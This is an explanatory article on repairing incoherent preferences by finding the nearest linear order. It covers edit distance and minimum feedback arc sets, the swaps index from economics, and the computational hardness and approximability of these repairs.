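1. Delete a minimum feedback arc set, which is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. A tie counts here as a cycle of two arrows.
2. Rank the options one at a time, each time choosing one that no remaining option beats.

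There are often several ways to carry out each step, and the procedure returns every order it can reach. niplav proves that these are exactly the orders at the smallest edit distance.

The proof comes down to counting. A linear order of n options has n(n−1)/2 arrows. Suppose the original graph has m arrows and a repair deletes r of them. It keeps m − r, so it has to add n(n−1)/2 − (m − r) to complete the order. The total number of changes is

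n(n−1)/2 − m + 2r.

Only r depends on the repair, so the nearest orders are those that delete the fewest arrows. A linear order has no cycles, so the deleted arrows must break every cycle in the original graph. There must therefore be at least as many of them as in a minimum feedback arc set.

In the other direction, deleting a minimum feedback arc set leaves a graph with no cycles, so there is always an option that no other remaining option beats. Someone can therefore complete the ranking by repeatedly choosing such an option next, without deleting any more arrows. The ranking cannot agree with any deleted arrow, because then the other deletions would have been enough to break every cycle.

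### Seven options and 49 answers

niplav's main example has seven options and seven strict preferences: a over b, b over c, c over d, c over e, e over f, f over g, and g over b. Five of these form a cycle that runs from b through c, e, f and g and back to b. Deleting any one of the five breaks the cycle. A linear order of seven options has 21 arrows, and six of the original arrows remain, so the method adds another 15. The distance is 1 + 15 = 16.

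Of the 5,040 linear orders of seven options, 49 lie at this distance. How many of them give up a particular preference depends on how much freedom the remaining preferences leave:

| Preference given up | What the other six preferences require | Nearest orders |
|---|---|---|
| g over b | a, b, c, e, f, g in that order, with d anywhere below c | 4 |
| b over c | c, e, f, g, b in that order, with a above b and d below c | 29 |
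| c over e | e, f, g, b, c, d in that order, with a above b | 4 |
| e over f | f, g, b, c in that order, then d and e either way round, with a above b | 6 |
| f over g | g, b, c, e, f in that order, with a above b and d below c | 6 |

The second row has 29 orders because a and d can go almost anywhere. There are five places for d below c. In four of them d is above b, and a then has six possible places. In the fifth d comes last, and a has five. That makes 4 × 6 + 5 = 29.

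The cycle accounts for only five of the nearest orders. If the agent had also preferred a to everything else and everything else to d, there would be exactly five, one for each place to cut the cycle. The other 44 exist because the agent has not compared a and d with most of the options. Missing comparisons can therefore add far more possible repairs than a cycle does.

They also distort any attempt to treat the 49 orders as votes. Most of the orders give up the preference for b over c because doing so leaves the most ways to place a and d, so the majority is no evidence that this preference is the mistaken one.

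Some of the 49 orders are hard to accept as repairs. One is c, d, e, f, g, a, b, which ranks d four places above a. Yet the agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, and nothing in the original preferences favours d over a. The method permits this order because it counts only the comparisons the agent has made, and the agent has never compared a with d directly.

niplav raises the question of whether to add all the implied preferences before making the repair, so that x counts as at least as good as y whenever a chain of arrows leads from x to y. In this example, that would put a first and d last, as seems right. But chains also lead from each option in the cycle to every other, so all five would become tied, and the method would return all 120 ways of ordering them. It would be better to add only the implied preferences that do not run around the cycle, which would leave the five sensible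 orders.

Gaps are hard to avoid because people keep learning to distinguish new options. In another of niplav's examples, an agent prefers having a fruit to having nothing, then discovers two kinds of fruit, apples and tomatoes. It prefers both to nothing, but has no preference between them. Two orders are equally near to these preferences, one with apples above tomatoes and one with tomatoes above apples, and the agent's earlier preferences don't favour either.

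Some cyclic preferences have only one nearest order. Suppose the agent prefers a to b and c, b to c and d, c to d, and d to a. The nearest order is a, b, c, d, which reverses only the preference for d over a. Both a, b, d and a, c, d form cycles, and d over a is the only preference in both. When the agent has compared every pair of options, the other comparisons can show which preference to reverse.

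### How often there is a single answer

To find out how common such cases are, niplav generated every possible graph with up to five options and counted the nearest orders of each. There are too many graphs with six or seven options to check them all, so *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* samples those at random.

| Options | Graphs checked | Graphs with one nearest order | Average number of nearest orders | Possible linear orders |
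|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 (all) | 8 (50%) | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 512 (all) | 144 (28.1%) | 2.625 | 6 |
| 4 | 65,536 (all) | 10,752 (16.4%) | 4.91 | 24 |
| 5 | 33,554,432 (all) | 3,306,240 (9.9%) | 9.43 | 120 |
| 6 | 90,927 (sample) | 5,660 (6.2%) | 18.1 | 720 |
| 7 | 1,580 (sample) | 57 (3.6%) | 36.4 | 5,040 |

As options are added, the share of graphs with a single nearest linear order falls steadily, and the average number of nearest orders roughly doubles with each extra option. This surprised niplav. But the method also rules out a growing share of the possible orders. With seven options, on average fewer than 1% of the linear orders tie for nearest.

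niplav conjectures that the average number of answers grows without limit, but tried and failed to prove it. The worst case is certain, however. If the agent has no preferences at all, every linear order is equally near, so there are n! answers.

With three options, the cases can be checked by hand to see where the ambiguity comes from. An arrow from an option to itself never affects the answer, so the 512 graphs reduce to 64 cases. Of these, 18 have a single nearest order and 46 have several. Only two of the 46 contain a cycle of three strict preferences. The other 44 are ambiguous only because of gaps and ties.

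The census therefore overstates the problem for anyone who has compared most of the options. It gives every graph equal weight, so on average a quarter of the pairs are unranked and another quarter are tied. Among the eight graphs in which the agent strictly ranks all three pairs, six have a single nearest order. Real preferences are unlikely to resemble randomly drawn graphs, so we can't use the census to estimate how many nearest orders a typical person's preferences would have.

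### What the nearest orders preserve

Identity is the criterion that a repair should leave coherent preferences unchanged. Edit distance satisfies it when those preferences form a linear order, because such an order is at distance 0 only from itself. But the method breaks every tie, so someone who likes tea and coffee equally would have to start preferring one of them.

Allowing ties in the repaired ranking would solve this, but it would bias the method toward strict preferences. Other things being equal, the method would add a strict preference between two unranked options rather than treat them as equally good, because a strict preference takes one new arrow and indifference takes two.

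The method does better at limiting the effects of a cycle. Suppose the shopper with cyclic preferences among three boxes of Christmas ornaments prefers each box to every kind of candle. niplav proves that all the nearest orders then rank the ornaments above the candles. More generally, if an agent strictly prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, all the nearest orders rank that group above the other options.

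If the agent prefers every option in a group to every option outside it, a nearest order must keep the whole group on top. In any order that doesn't, some outside option y stands directly above a group member x. Swapping x and y restores the agent's preference for x over y and changes no other comparison. The swapped order is therefore nearer to the original preferences by 2, so the first order was not a nearest one. It follows that, in a nearest order, an option the agent prefers to all others always comes first, and one it likes less than all others always comes last.

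A more demanding criterion concerns the parts of the agent's preferences that are already consistent. Someone might rank fruit and dairy products consistently within each group, but have cycles when she compares foods across the two groups. Ideally, a repair would not change her ranking of fruit. A set of options is a consistent part if the agent strictly ranks every pair in it without any cycle, and it is maximal if adding any other option would break this condition. niplav asks that each maximal consistent part survive intact in at least one of the orders that a repair returns.

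Edit distance fails this test with only four options. Suppose the agent prefers c to both a and b, prefers both a and b to d, and prefers d to c, but has not ranked a against b. There are two cycles, one through a and one through b, and the only preference they share is d over c. The nearest orders are c, a, b, d and c, b, a, d, each at distance 3, and both reverse that preference. Yet c and d form a maximal consistent part, since adding either a or b would create a cycle.

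Keeping d over c would mean reversing two other preferences, one in each cycle. That is a good reason to give it up if all five preferences are equally firm. But if the agent is sure about d over c and made the other comparisons casually, the method gives up the wrong preference. niplav shows that there can also be consistent parts of any size that no nearest order keeps intact.

Such losses are rare when there are few options. niplav found that every maximal consistent part survives in every nearest order in 496 of the 512 graphs with three options. The same is true of 57,728 of the 65,536 graphs with four options, so the share drops from 97% to 88%. niplav conjectures that this share falls to zero as the number of options grows, and that the nearest orders eventually preserve almost none of the consistent parts on average. The second conjecture is a long extrapolation, because the nearest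 orders still preserved over 90% of the consistent parts on average in the largest graphs niplav checked.

### A limit on every repair

A different rule could preserve every maximal consistent part, but it would sometimes have to return an enormous number of orders. niplav proves this with a stack of cycles. Each level of the stack has three options, α, β and γ, and the agent prefers α to β, β to γ and γ to α. It also prefers every option on a higher level to every option on a lower one. The proof has three steps:

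- Every maximal consistent part contains exactly two options from each level. It cannot contain all three, because they form a cycle, and if it contained fewer than two, one could add another without creating a cycle. There are three ways to choose a pair on each level, so a stack of n cycles has 3^n maximal consistent parts.
- A linear order can agree with at most two of the three preferences on each level. For example, ranking α above β above γ keeps the first two preferences but reverses the third. One order can therefore preserve at most 2^n of the parts.
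- Preserving all 3^n parts takes at least 3^n / 2^n = 1.5^n orders.

With ten cycles, there are 59,049 maximal consistent parts and each order preserves at most 1,024 of them, so the rule must return at least 58 orders. With twenty cycles, it must return more than 3,300. No rule that preserves every maximal consistent part can keep the number of orders below a fixed power of the number of options.

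Edit distance preserves every part of this particular stack only because it returns so many orders. It can break each of the ten cycles in three ways, which gives 59,049 nearest orders.

The result is less of a problem because a large set of orders can be described without listing them. For the stack, the levels stay in place and any one preference on each level may be reversed. niplav points out that the consistent parts have a similarly compact description, and suspects that other graphs do not allow one, but has found no example.

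### Other ways to measure a small change

Edit distance is only one measure of how much a ranking has changed. Ha and Haddawy (1998), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, compare several measures because they want a recommendation system to start from the stored preferences of the earlier user most like the new one. Where these conflict with what the new user has said, Ha and Haddawy propose changing the stored preferences as little as possible.

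In their example, Xaviera prefers a blues pub to a movie and a movie to a basketball game. Yvette ranks basketball first, the pub second and the movie last. Zelda's ranking is the reverse of Xaviera's. If we count the pairs on which two people disagree, Yvette is closer to Xaviera than Zelda is, because Yvette disagrees with her about two of the three pairs and Zelda about all three. But Spearman's footrule, a classical measure, adds up how many places each option moves, and by that measure Yvette and Zelda are equally far from Xaviera. Ha and Haddawy leave open which measure is best. For repair, counting pairs has the practical advantage that it also works for cyclic preferences, which don't give each option a place in a ranking.

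Which change is smallest also depends on what is counted. People often hold general preferences that settle many comparisons at once. A diner who prefers fish to meat whatever the wine has one general preference, but with two wines to choose from, it yields at least two pairwise preferences. If a repair deletes only the one for red wine, the rest no longer matches her general preference.

Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026) show in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences* that deleting a minimum feedback arc set can leave a graph that no selection of the original rules would produce. They therefore discard whole rules instead. The smallest change can then mean either discarding as few rules as possible or discarding the rules whose removal loses the fewest pairwise preferences.

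Discarding the fewest rules conflicts with removing the fewest pairwise preferences. Rauer and colleagues generated random sets of rules and merged them three at a time, as if three people had to agree. For the simpler kind of rule they tested, discarding the fewest rules removed on average 1.06 times as many pairwise preferences as necessary, while removing the fewest pairwise preferences discarded 1.61 times as many rules as necessary. For a richer kind of rule, the figures were 1.3 and 1.56. On this evidence, discarding the fewest rules is usually the better compromise, at least if the diner can't keep part of a rule by adding an exception.

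### The economists' version

Choices can also depend on the whole menu. Someone might choose a when the options are a and b, but choose b once c is available. niplav suspects that a graph of pairwise preferences cannot record this. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, avoid the problem by working directly with a record of menus and choices and looking for the linear order that comes closest to explaining it.

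For any given order, each choice's score is the number of options on the menu that rank above the chosen one. These options would have to swap places with the chosen one to make it the best available. An order's total is the sum of these scores, each weighted by how often the choice appears in the record. The swaps index is the lowest total among all orders, and the order with that total is the swaps preference.

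Suppose the record looks like this:

| Menu | Choice | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | 45% |
| y, z | y | 45% |
| x, z | z | 5% |
| x, y, z | y | 5% |

The order x, y, z matches the choices in the first two rows. In each of the other two, one available option ranks above the chosen one, which adds 0.05, for a total of 0.10. Every other order puts y above x or z above y, so its total is at least 0.45. The swaps index is therefore 0.10, and the swaps preference is x, y, z. Edit distance would use only the three pairwise choices, which form a cycle, so three orders would be equally near. If the person had faced only the pairs, each equally often, the same three orders would tie under the swaps index, because both methods would then count reversals.

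The frequencies break the tie, but how often this person faced each menu may have depended on what the shops stocked, which is no reason to trust one of her preferences more than another. She never chose x when z was available, yet the swaps preference ranks x above z because she rarely faced the menu of x and z. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rival criterion, which ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. As Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge, this criterion ranks z above x.

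Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps preference is unique for all possible records except a set of measure zero. This is compatible with niplav's census because frequencies in the theorem can take any value, which makes exact ties between orders rare. Ties are common in an experiment that presents each pair of options once, since every choice then has the same frequency. The theorem also helps little when the record lacks most menus, as it usually will.

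### What the swaps index measures

The swaps index differs from earlier measures of inconsistency in how it treats bad mistakes. If someone usually chooses in line with a ranking of ten options but once takes the second best of the ten, the index gives that choice 1 point. It would give the choice 9 points if she had taken the worst. Houtman and Maks's measure, which counts how many observations one must discard to make the rest consistent, treats the two mistakes alike. The money pump index of Echenique, Lee and Shum adds up how much money a trader could extract from each cycle in a consumer's purchases, but it doesn't identify a ranking she could adopt.

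Counting places is still a crude way to measure the size of a mistake. Someone who picks the worst of ten almost identical wines scores 9 points, while someone who picks a spoiled bottle over a good one scores only 1, because the swaps index gives every pair of options equal weight. This equal weighting follows from seven axioms, which Apesteguia and Ballester prove single out the index up to a choice of scale. One, Neutrality, requires that renaming the options make no difference. Another, Disjoint Composition, treats a small number of mistaken choices from a large menu as equivalent to mistaken choices of the same option from two smaller menus that divide up its rivals.

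The best argument for the swaps preference is that it can recover someone's true ranking from choices that contain mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester assume that if she truly prefers one option to another, she chooses it at least as often as the other, counting all the menus that contain both. Under this condition, her true ranking is always a swaps preference, and it is the only one if every menu appears in the record. The proof again swaps neighbours. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order never worsens the ranking's fit to the choices, and repeating this leads to the true ranking.

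Several standard models of error meet the condition, including one in which random noise affects how good each option seems and one in which the person occasionally picks the wrong option by accident. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) reports a similar result for another model of choice, in which the index also falls as people deliberate more. Lu and Netzer extend the result to consumers who choose among infinitely many bundles of goods, but their extension requires a condition that some models of interest violate.

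The condition fails when people overlook good options. If the best restaurant in town is on a side street that few visitors notice, few will choose it, and the swaps preference may rank it too low. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest a modified index for such cases.

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) raises a different objection, that the index largely ignores violations of stochastic transitivity. In its weak form, stochastic transitivity requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she also chooses x over z at least half the time. Suppose one person decides between every two options by tossing a coin. Half of her choices go against any ranking, so her index is 0.5. A second person chooses x over y, y over z and z over x 60% of the time each. The ranking x, y, z conflicts with 40%, 40% and 60% of her choices in the three pairs,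 so her index is about 0.47. The index rates her as more rational than the coin-tosser, even though only her tendencies form a cycle.

Whether that is a defect depends on what the cycle represents. If she has a true ranking and her choices contain errors, the theorem's condition cannot hold, because whatever that ranking is, she chooses the worse option more often in at least one pair. If she really prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, there is no true ranking to recover, and the swaps preference is just the ranking that overrules the fewest of her choices.

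## Why the nearest acyclic ordering is hard to find

Repairing preferences by the smallest change means finding a linear order that reverses as few strict preferences as possible. A person can do this by hand for three or four options. As the number of options grows, no known method finds such an order quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring the smallest change, because it is easy to check preferences for cycles and to replace them with some order that has none.

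### Two easy tasks and a hard one

One can check strict preferences for cycles by building a list, each time adding an option that no remaining option beats. If the list ends up including every option, there is no cycle, and the list is a linear order that agrees with all the preferences. If instead every remaining option loses to another remaining one, there is a cycle, because moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an earlier option. This procedure, called topological sorting, takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of options plus the number of preferences, so a computer can check thousands of options almost instantly.

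Finding some order without cycles is even easier, since listing the options alphabetically works, but that order ignores what the agent prefers.

The hard task is finding the order that discards as little of the original preferences as possible. Stony Brook University illustrates the problem with a schedule in which job A must come before B, B before C, and C before A. Topological sorting can show that the schedule is impossible, but one must still find the smallest set of constraints to drop. Dropping any one constraint fixes a single cycle, but when many cycles overlap, dropping one constraint may break several at once, so the best place to cut one cycle depends on where one cuts the others. The number of cycles can also grow exponentially with the number of options, so listing and comparing them all is impractical.

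### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or cube. A method whose steps double with each additional option is not fast in this sense. Adding forty options multiplies its steps by about a trillion.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) states the repair problem as such a question: given a graph and a number K, can one remove at most K arrows so that no cycle is left? A list of the arrows to remove proves a "yes", because topological sorting can quickly check that removing them leaves no cycle. Finding such a list may take much longer.

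A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (Johnson, 2012) recounts that Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently introduced the concept in 1971, and that Richard Karp showed a year later how widely it applies. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods. But a fast method for any NP-complete problem would provide one for all of them, and decades of work on thousands of these problems have not produced one.

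In Karp's *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* (1972, reprinted in 2010), the minimum feedback arc set problem is one of 21 problems shown to be NP-complete. The proof translates another hard problem into it. Suppose a museum has corridors that meet at junctions, and wants to post as few guards as possible at the junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. This problem, vertex cover, is NP-hard. To translate it into preferences:

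1. For each junction u, create two options, u and u′, and a preference for u over u′.
2. For each corridor between u and v, add a preference for u′ over v and one for v′ over u.

Each corridor now produces a cycle in which u is preferred to u′, u′ to v, v to v′, and v′ to u. Deleting the preference for u over u′ corresponds to posting a guard at u, and it breaks every cycle that passes through u′. Deleting a corridor preference such as u′ over v is never better, because every cycle that uses it also uses u over u′. The smallest number of deletions therefore equals the smallest number of guards, so a fast method for finding the nearest order would also give a fast method for placing the guards.

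### Agents that have compared every pair

The museum's preferences leave most pairs of options unranked, and these gaps might cause the difficulty. Karp's result doesn't settle whether the problem is also hard for a tournament, in which the agent strictly prefers one option to the other in every pair. The name comes from round-robin tournaments in sports, where every player plays every other and each match has a winner.

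Finding the linear order nearest to a tournament is known as Slater's problem, and it is NP-hard. *On the complexity of Slater's problems* (Hudry 2010) defines the distance between a tournament and a linear order as the number of pairs on which they disagree. Edit distance counts each such pair twice. A tournament has exactly one strict preference between each pair of options, so a linear order at edit distance 2k is one that reverses exactly k preferences. niplav uses this to show that repair by edit distance is also NP-hard, since a fast repair method would solve Slater's problem fast.

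Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen conjectured that last step in 1992. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman came close to establishing it in 2005 with a proof that relied on a randomized translation. Alon removed the randomness in *Ranking tournaments*, and Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007) independently found a similar proof in *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments*.

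Both proofs turn preferences with gaps into a tournament from which the original answer can be recovered. Charbit and colleagues replace every option with k copies, which are consistently ranked among themselves. If the agent prefers a to b, it now prefers every copy of a to every copy of b, so giving up that preference takes k² reversals instead of one. If a and b are unranked, the k² comparisons between their copies follow a pattern so evenly mixed that every order reverses about half of them. These comparisons therefore add nearly the same number of reversals to every order's total. Subtracting that number from the smallest total, dividing by k² and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the smallest number of deletions needed to make the original graph acyclic.

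The rounding works only if there are very many copies. By the formula of Charbit and colleagues, three options become 786,432, and ten become more than ten billion. The proof needs only polynomial growth, and the total grows as about the seventh power of the number of options. But nobody's preferences look like the tournaments this produces, and the proof does not show that the problem is hard for tournaments that arise naturally.

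*Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2005) gives a more direct proof that shows more clearly where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and clauses such as "x is true or y is false". The aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, which is NP-hard. Each variable becomes six large groups of options, three of which form a cycle. There are three equally good ways to break this cycle, which put the group for "true", the group for "false" or a neutral group on top. Each clause becomes a single option, which saves a fixed number of reversals if it can be placed directly below a top group that satisfies it. Any nearest order therefore contains a best solution to the puzzle. Each cycle is easy to break on its own, but the best way to break it depends on how the others are broken.

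### One nearest order, all of them, or only the top option

niplav's method returns every nearest order, which raises a separate difficulty. For an agent with no preferences at all among 20 options, it takes no effort to find one, but listing all 2.4 × 10^18 would take 77 years at a billion orders per second. That has nothing to do with NP-hardness, since the output is simply too long. But asking for one order instead of all of them does not remove the hardness, because finding even a single nearest order is NP-hard for tournaments.

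Finding an option that comes first in one of the nearest orders is no easier than finding a whole nearest order, even though that option might be all an agent needs to make a choice. Suppose someone claims that x is such an option and produces an order with x on top that reverses 12 preferences. The order supports the claim only if every other order reverses at least 12, and there may be no short proof of that.

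Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, established exactly how hard it is to decide whether an option x comes first in some nearest order. The problem is as hard as any that a fast method could solve if it could submit a batch of NP questions all at once and use the answers. Such a batch is enough here because one can ask, for every K, whether K reversals are enough, and whether K reversals are enough with x on top. If the smallest K is the same in both cases, x comes first in some nearest order. Lampis proved the converse, that every problem in this class can be translated into a question about which option comes first. Most computer scientists believe that the class is much larger than NP.

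The result holds even for tournaments produced by majority votes among seven voters, each with a coherent ranking. An agent made up of seven coherent parts that decide between options by majority vote could therefore have preferences this hard to repair.

### Exact answers for modest numbers of options

With at most a few dozen options, we can find a nearest order without examining every order. Some option must come last, and putting it there reverses exactly the preferences that rank it above another option, whatever order the others are in. Ordering the others is then the same problem with one option fewer.

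Let best(S) be the smallest number of preferences that any order of the options in a set S must reverse. Then best(S) is 0 if S has one member, and otherwise

best(S) = the minimum, over each x in S, of best(S without x) + the number of options in S that x beats.

In the earlier example, an agent prefers a to b and c, b to c and d, c to d, and d to a. Putting d last reverses only the preference for d over a, and a, b, c can stand in that order with no further reversals, so the total is 1. Putting a last reverses a over b and a over c, and b, c, d need no further reversals, so the total is 2. Putting c last reverses c over d and leaves a cycle among a, b and d, which takes one more reversal to break, so the total is also 2. Putting b last reverses b over c and b over d and leaves a cycle among a, c and d, which again takes one more reversal, so the total is 3. The nearest order therefore puts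 d last.

A computer can work up from small sets to large ones and store each answer in a table. A set of n options has 2^n subsets. Each subset has up to n choices of last option, and each choice requires counting up to n comparisons, so the method takes about 2^n × n² steps. For 20 options, that is about 4 × 10^8 steps, which take seconds, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. For 40 options, it is nearly 2 × 10^15 steps and a table with a trillion entries, which is impractical for most purposes.

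The same table can count the nearest orders without listing them. The count for each set is the sum of the counts for all the last options that tie for the minimum. In niplav's example with seven options and 49 nearest orders, the table would have only 128 entries.

In many cases, the difficulty depends more on how incoherent the agent is than on how many options there are. If an agent has compared every pair and its preferences contain a cycle, they contain a cycle of three options, because any longer cycle has a comparison across it that creates a shorter one. At least one of the three preferences in that cycle has to be reversed. A search can try reversing each in turn, look for another cycle of three after each reversal, and continue until no cycle is left or the allowed number of reversals runs out. If five reversals are enough, there are at most 3^5 = 243 combinations to try, even with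 a hundred options, whereas a table covering every subset of those options would have about 10^30 entries. Refined versions of this search replace the 3 with about 2.4, and later methods do better still. There are comparable but more complicated methods for agents that have not compared every pair.

Conitzer found another shortcut for agents that treat several options alike. Suppose a diner compares many foods, and each food that isn't a fruit either beats every fruit or loses to every fruit. Then some nearest order keeps all the fruits together. To see why, take an order that splits the fruits into two blocks. If the foods between the blocks mostly beat the fruits, one can move the upper block down to join the lower one. If they mostly lose, one can move the lower block up. Neither move increases the number of reversed preferences. One can therefore rank the fruits separately and replace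 them in the main problem with a single option, weighted by the number of fruits.

To find such a group, start with two options and add every option that beats one of them and loses to the other. Repeat this for each pair in the enlarged group until there is nothing to add. If the group then includes every option, start again with another pair. This is fast, and if the preferences break down into small groups within groups, it solves the whole problem in time proportional to the number of options.

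Conitzer tested the shortcut on simulated elections in which voters preferred the candidates closest to them on one or more issues. With one issue, the majority preferences contain no cycles, and the shortcut solved every case immediately. With two issues, it made the search considerably faster, but a search was still needed. With ten issues and 191 voters, it again solved every case immediately, which surprised Conitzer. The problems were small, with at most a few dozen candidates, but the results suggest that preferences with some underlying structure are easier to repair than the worst cases.

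### Proving that no smaller change exists

Even when someone has found a nearest order, it can be hard to know that it is one. Cycles sometimes supply the proof. Number seven options from 0 to 6 and arrange them in a circle, and suppose that each beats the options one, two and four places behind it. The order 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 reverses 7 of the 21 preferences. No order can do better, because each of these seven triples forms a cycle and no two of them share a pair:

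{0, 1, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 0}, {5, 6, 1}, {6, 0, 2}.

At least one preference must be reversed in each triple, which makes at least seven reversals.

*Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) studies the tournaments in which a proof of this kind always exists, even if some preferences carry more weight than others. Researchers had worked out the structure of these tournaments in 2020, but their work did not yield a method for solving them. The paper gives fast methods for finding both the smallest set of preferences to give up and the collection of cycles that proves it is the smallest.

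Most large tournaments do not belong to this class. Every cycle uses at least three comparisons, so by counting cycles that share no comparisons, we can prove at most that a third of the comparisons must be reversed. The seven-option example belongs to a family of tournaments that Alon uses in his proof, and the larger members of this family require reversing close to half. For these larger tournaments, we therefore cannot prove that a repair is the smallest by counting separate cycles.

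### Settling for nearly the smallest change

If the smallest change is too hard to find, one could look for an order that comes close to it. A weak guarantee is easy to get. Given any linear order and its reverse, each strict preference agrees with exactly one of them, so one of the two keeps at least half of the agent's preferences. For example, if the agent has a strict preference between every pair of 20 options, either alphabetical order or its reverse keeps at least 95 of the 190 preferences.

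For some agents, reversing about half the comparisons is close to the best possible. *Dominant tournament families* (2020) cites Joel Spencer's result that, with n options, the number of reversals needed is always below half by an amount that grows at least as fast as n^1.5. Since the number of comparisons grows as n², this guaranteed advantage becomes a negligible share of the total. In random tournaments with many options, no order does much better than the alphabetical one.

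An agent with only a few cycles could keep almost all of its preferences, so it would want a method that keeps much more than half. But if its preferences have gaps, there may be no fast method that guarantees more than half. The unique games conjecture is an unproven assumption that a certain kind of constraint puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. If the conjecture is true, finding an order that keeps noticeably more than half of the preferences is NP-hard in the worst case, even when some order keeps nearly all of them.

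We can also judge an order by how many preferences it gives up. If the nearest order reverses five preferences out of 190, an order that reverses ten gives up twice as many as necessary, though it still keeps 95%. For preferences with gaps, no fast method is guaranteed to stay within 1.36 times the minimum unless P equals NP. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) explains that this limit comes from the museum guards problem, because translating that problem into preferences also preserves how far an answer is from the best one.

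The problem is easier for tournaments. Ranking the options by how many others they beat guarantees a total within a fixed multiple of the minimum. The best methods before 2006 guaranteed a total of at most 2.5 times the minimum on average with randomness, or three times without it. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy proved that for any margin above the minimum, such as 10% or 1%, there is a method that stays within it and whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of options.

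One method starts with a reasonably good order and moves one option at a time until no single move improves it. It then divides the order into smaller and smaller blocks, and decides for each block whether to reorder it with a second method, which makes few errors compared with the number of pairs of options in the block. If even the best order of a block must reverse many preferences, those errors hardly matter. If the best order reverses only a few, most options must already be near their right places, so the block can be split in two with little risk.

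The guarantee has more theoretical than practical value. In the 2006 version, a margin of 10% requires the method for reordering blocks to use an error setting of about 10^−111, and its running time grows exponentially with the inverse square of that setting, so no computer could carry it out. The first stage, moving single options, is practical, and Patrick Slater and his colleague Alway were already using it in 1961.

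Alon's paper helps explain why tournaments can be easy to approximate but hard to solve exactly. For any fixed fraction, however small, one can quickly order a tournament's n vertices so that the number of reversals exceeds the minimum by at most that fraction of n². But keeping the error within n^1.99, or within n raised to any other fixed power below 2, is NP-hard.

### Discarding options or choices

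An agent could also discard whole options, rather than comparisons, until the remaining ones are consistent. For a tournament, discarding as few as possible means finding the largest consistent part, which is also NP-hard and seems harder to approximate. A simple method is to find any cycle of three options, discard all three, and repeat until no such cycles remain. Since any solution must discard at least one option from each cycle, this removes at most three times as many as necessary. *A 7/3-Approximation for Feedback Vertex Sets in Tournaments* (2015) improves the factor from 3 to 7/3, and notes that no fast method can get below 2 if the unique games conjecture is true.

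The economists' measures of inconsistency are hard to compute for the same reason. If each observation is a choice between two options, discarding an observation means deleting an arrow, so computing Houtman and Maks's measure is the minimum feedback arc set problem. If someone has chosen once from every pair and never from a larger menu, Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index counts reversals, so finding the swaps preference solves Slater's problem.

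Not every such measure is hard to compute. The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index for consumers' purchases: the smallest single percentage by which all of a consumer's budgets would have to shrink for the inconsistencies to disappear. Checking whether the purchases are consistent at any given percentage is fast, so one can find the index by repeatedly halving the range of possible percentages. But the index measures how serious the inconsistency is without identifying which choices to correct, so it is little help with a repair.

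### Preferences stated as rules

Even checking for cycles becomes hard when an agent states general rules, like the diner who prefers fish to meat whatever the wine. A page of rules can cover more than a billion outcomes, since thirty yes-or-no features are enough to describe that many.

Suppose a diner follows four rules:

- With fish, white wine is better than red.
- With red wine, fish is better than meat.
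- With meat, red wine is better than white.
- With white wine, meat is better than fish.

Suppose someone prefers fish with white wine to fish with red, fish with red to meat with red, meat with red to meat with white, and meat with white to fish with white. These preferences form a cycle, which is easy to spot with only two features, the dish and the wine. With thirty features, a cycle could pass through too many outcomes to write down. Topological sorting is fast relative to the size of the graph of outcomes, but that graph can be exponentially larger than the list of preference rules that defines it.

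Rauer and colleagues cite a proof that checking such rules for consistency is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, with no limit on time. It includes everything in NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more. An agent whose preferences are stated as rules may therefore be unable to find out whether they need repair, whereas if the preferences are written out pair by pair, checking for cycles is easy and only the repair is hard.

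Rauer and colleagues therefore assume that the graph is already written out, and study which rules to discard. Choosing these rules is NP-complete, whether the aim is to discard as few rules as possible or lose as few pairwise preferences as possible. If every rule produces just one pairwise preference, both aims reduce to finding a minimum feedback arc set.

Their method avoids listing every cycle:

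1. Search the graph for some cycles.
2. Use a standard optimisation program to find the cheapest set of rules whose removal breaks those cycles.
3. Remove the rules and search again. If any cycles are left, add them to the list and return to step 2.

When no cycles are left, the solution must be the smallest change that removes every cycle, because breaking all of them takes at least as much change as breaking only the listed ones. In the worst case the method needs an exponential number of rounds, but in practice a small sample of cycles is often enough.

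Merged sets of about 470 simple rules over nine features produced about 4,000 pairwise preferences. For these sets, the method took at most 90 seconds to find the repair that loses the fewest pairwise preferences, while finding an ordinary minimum feedback arc set in a graph of that size took more than 10,000 seconds. Rauer and colleagues suggest that the method is faster because a contradiction between two rules can produce many near-identical cycles, all of which disappear when one of the rules is removed. An algorithm that treats each pairwise preference separately has to deal with those cycles one by one.

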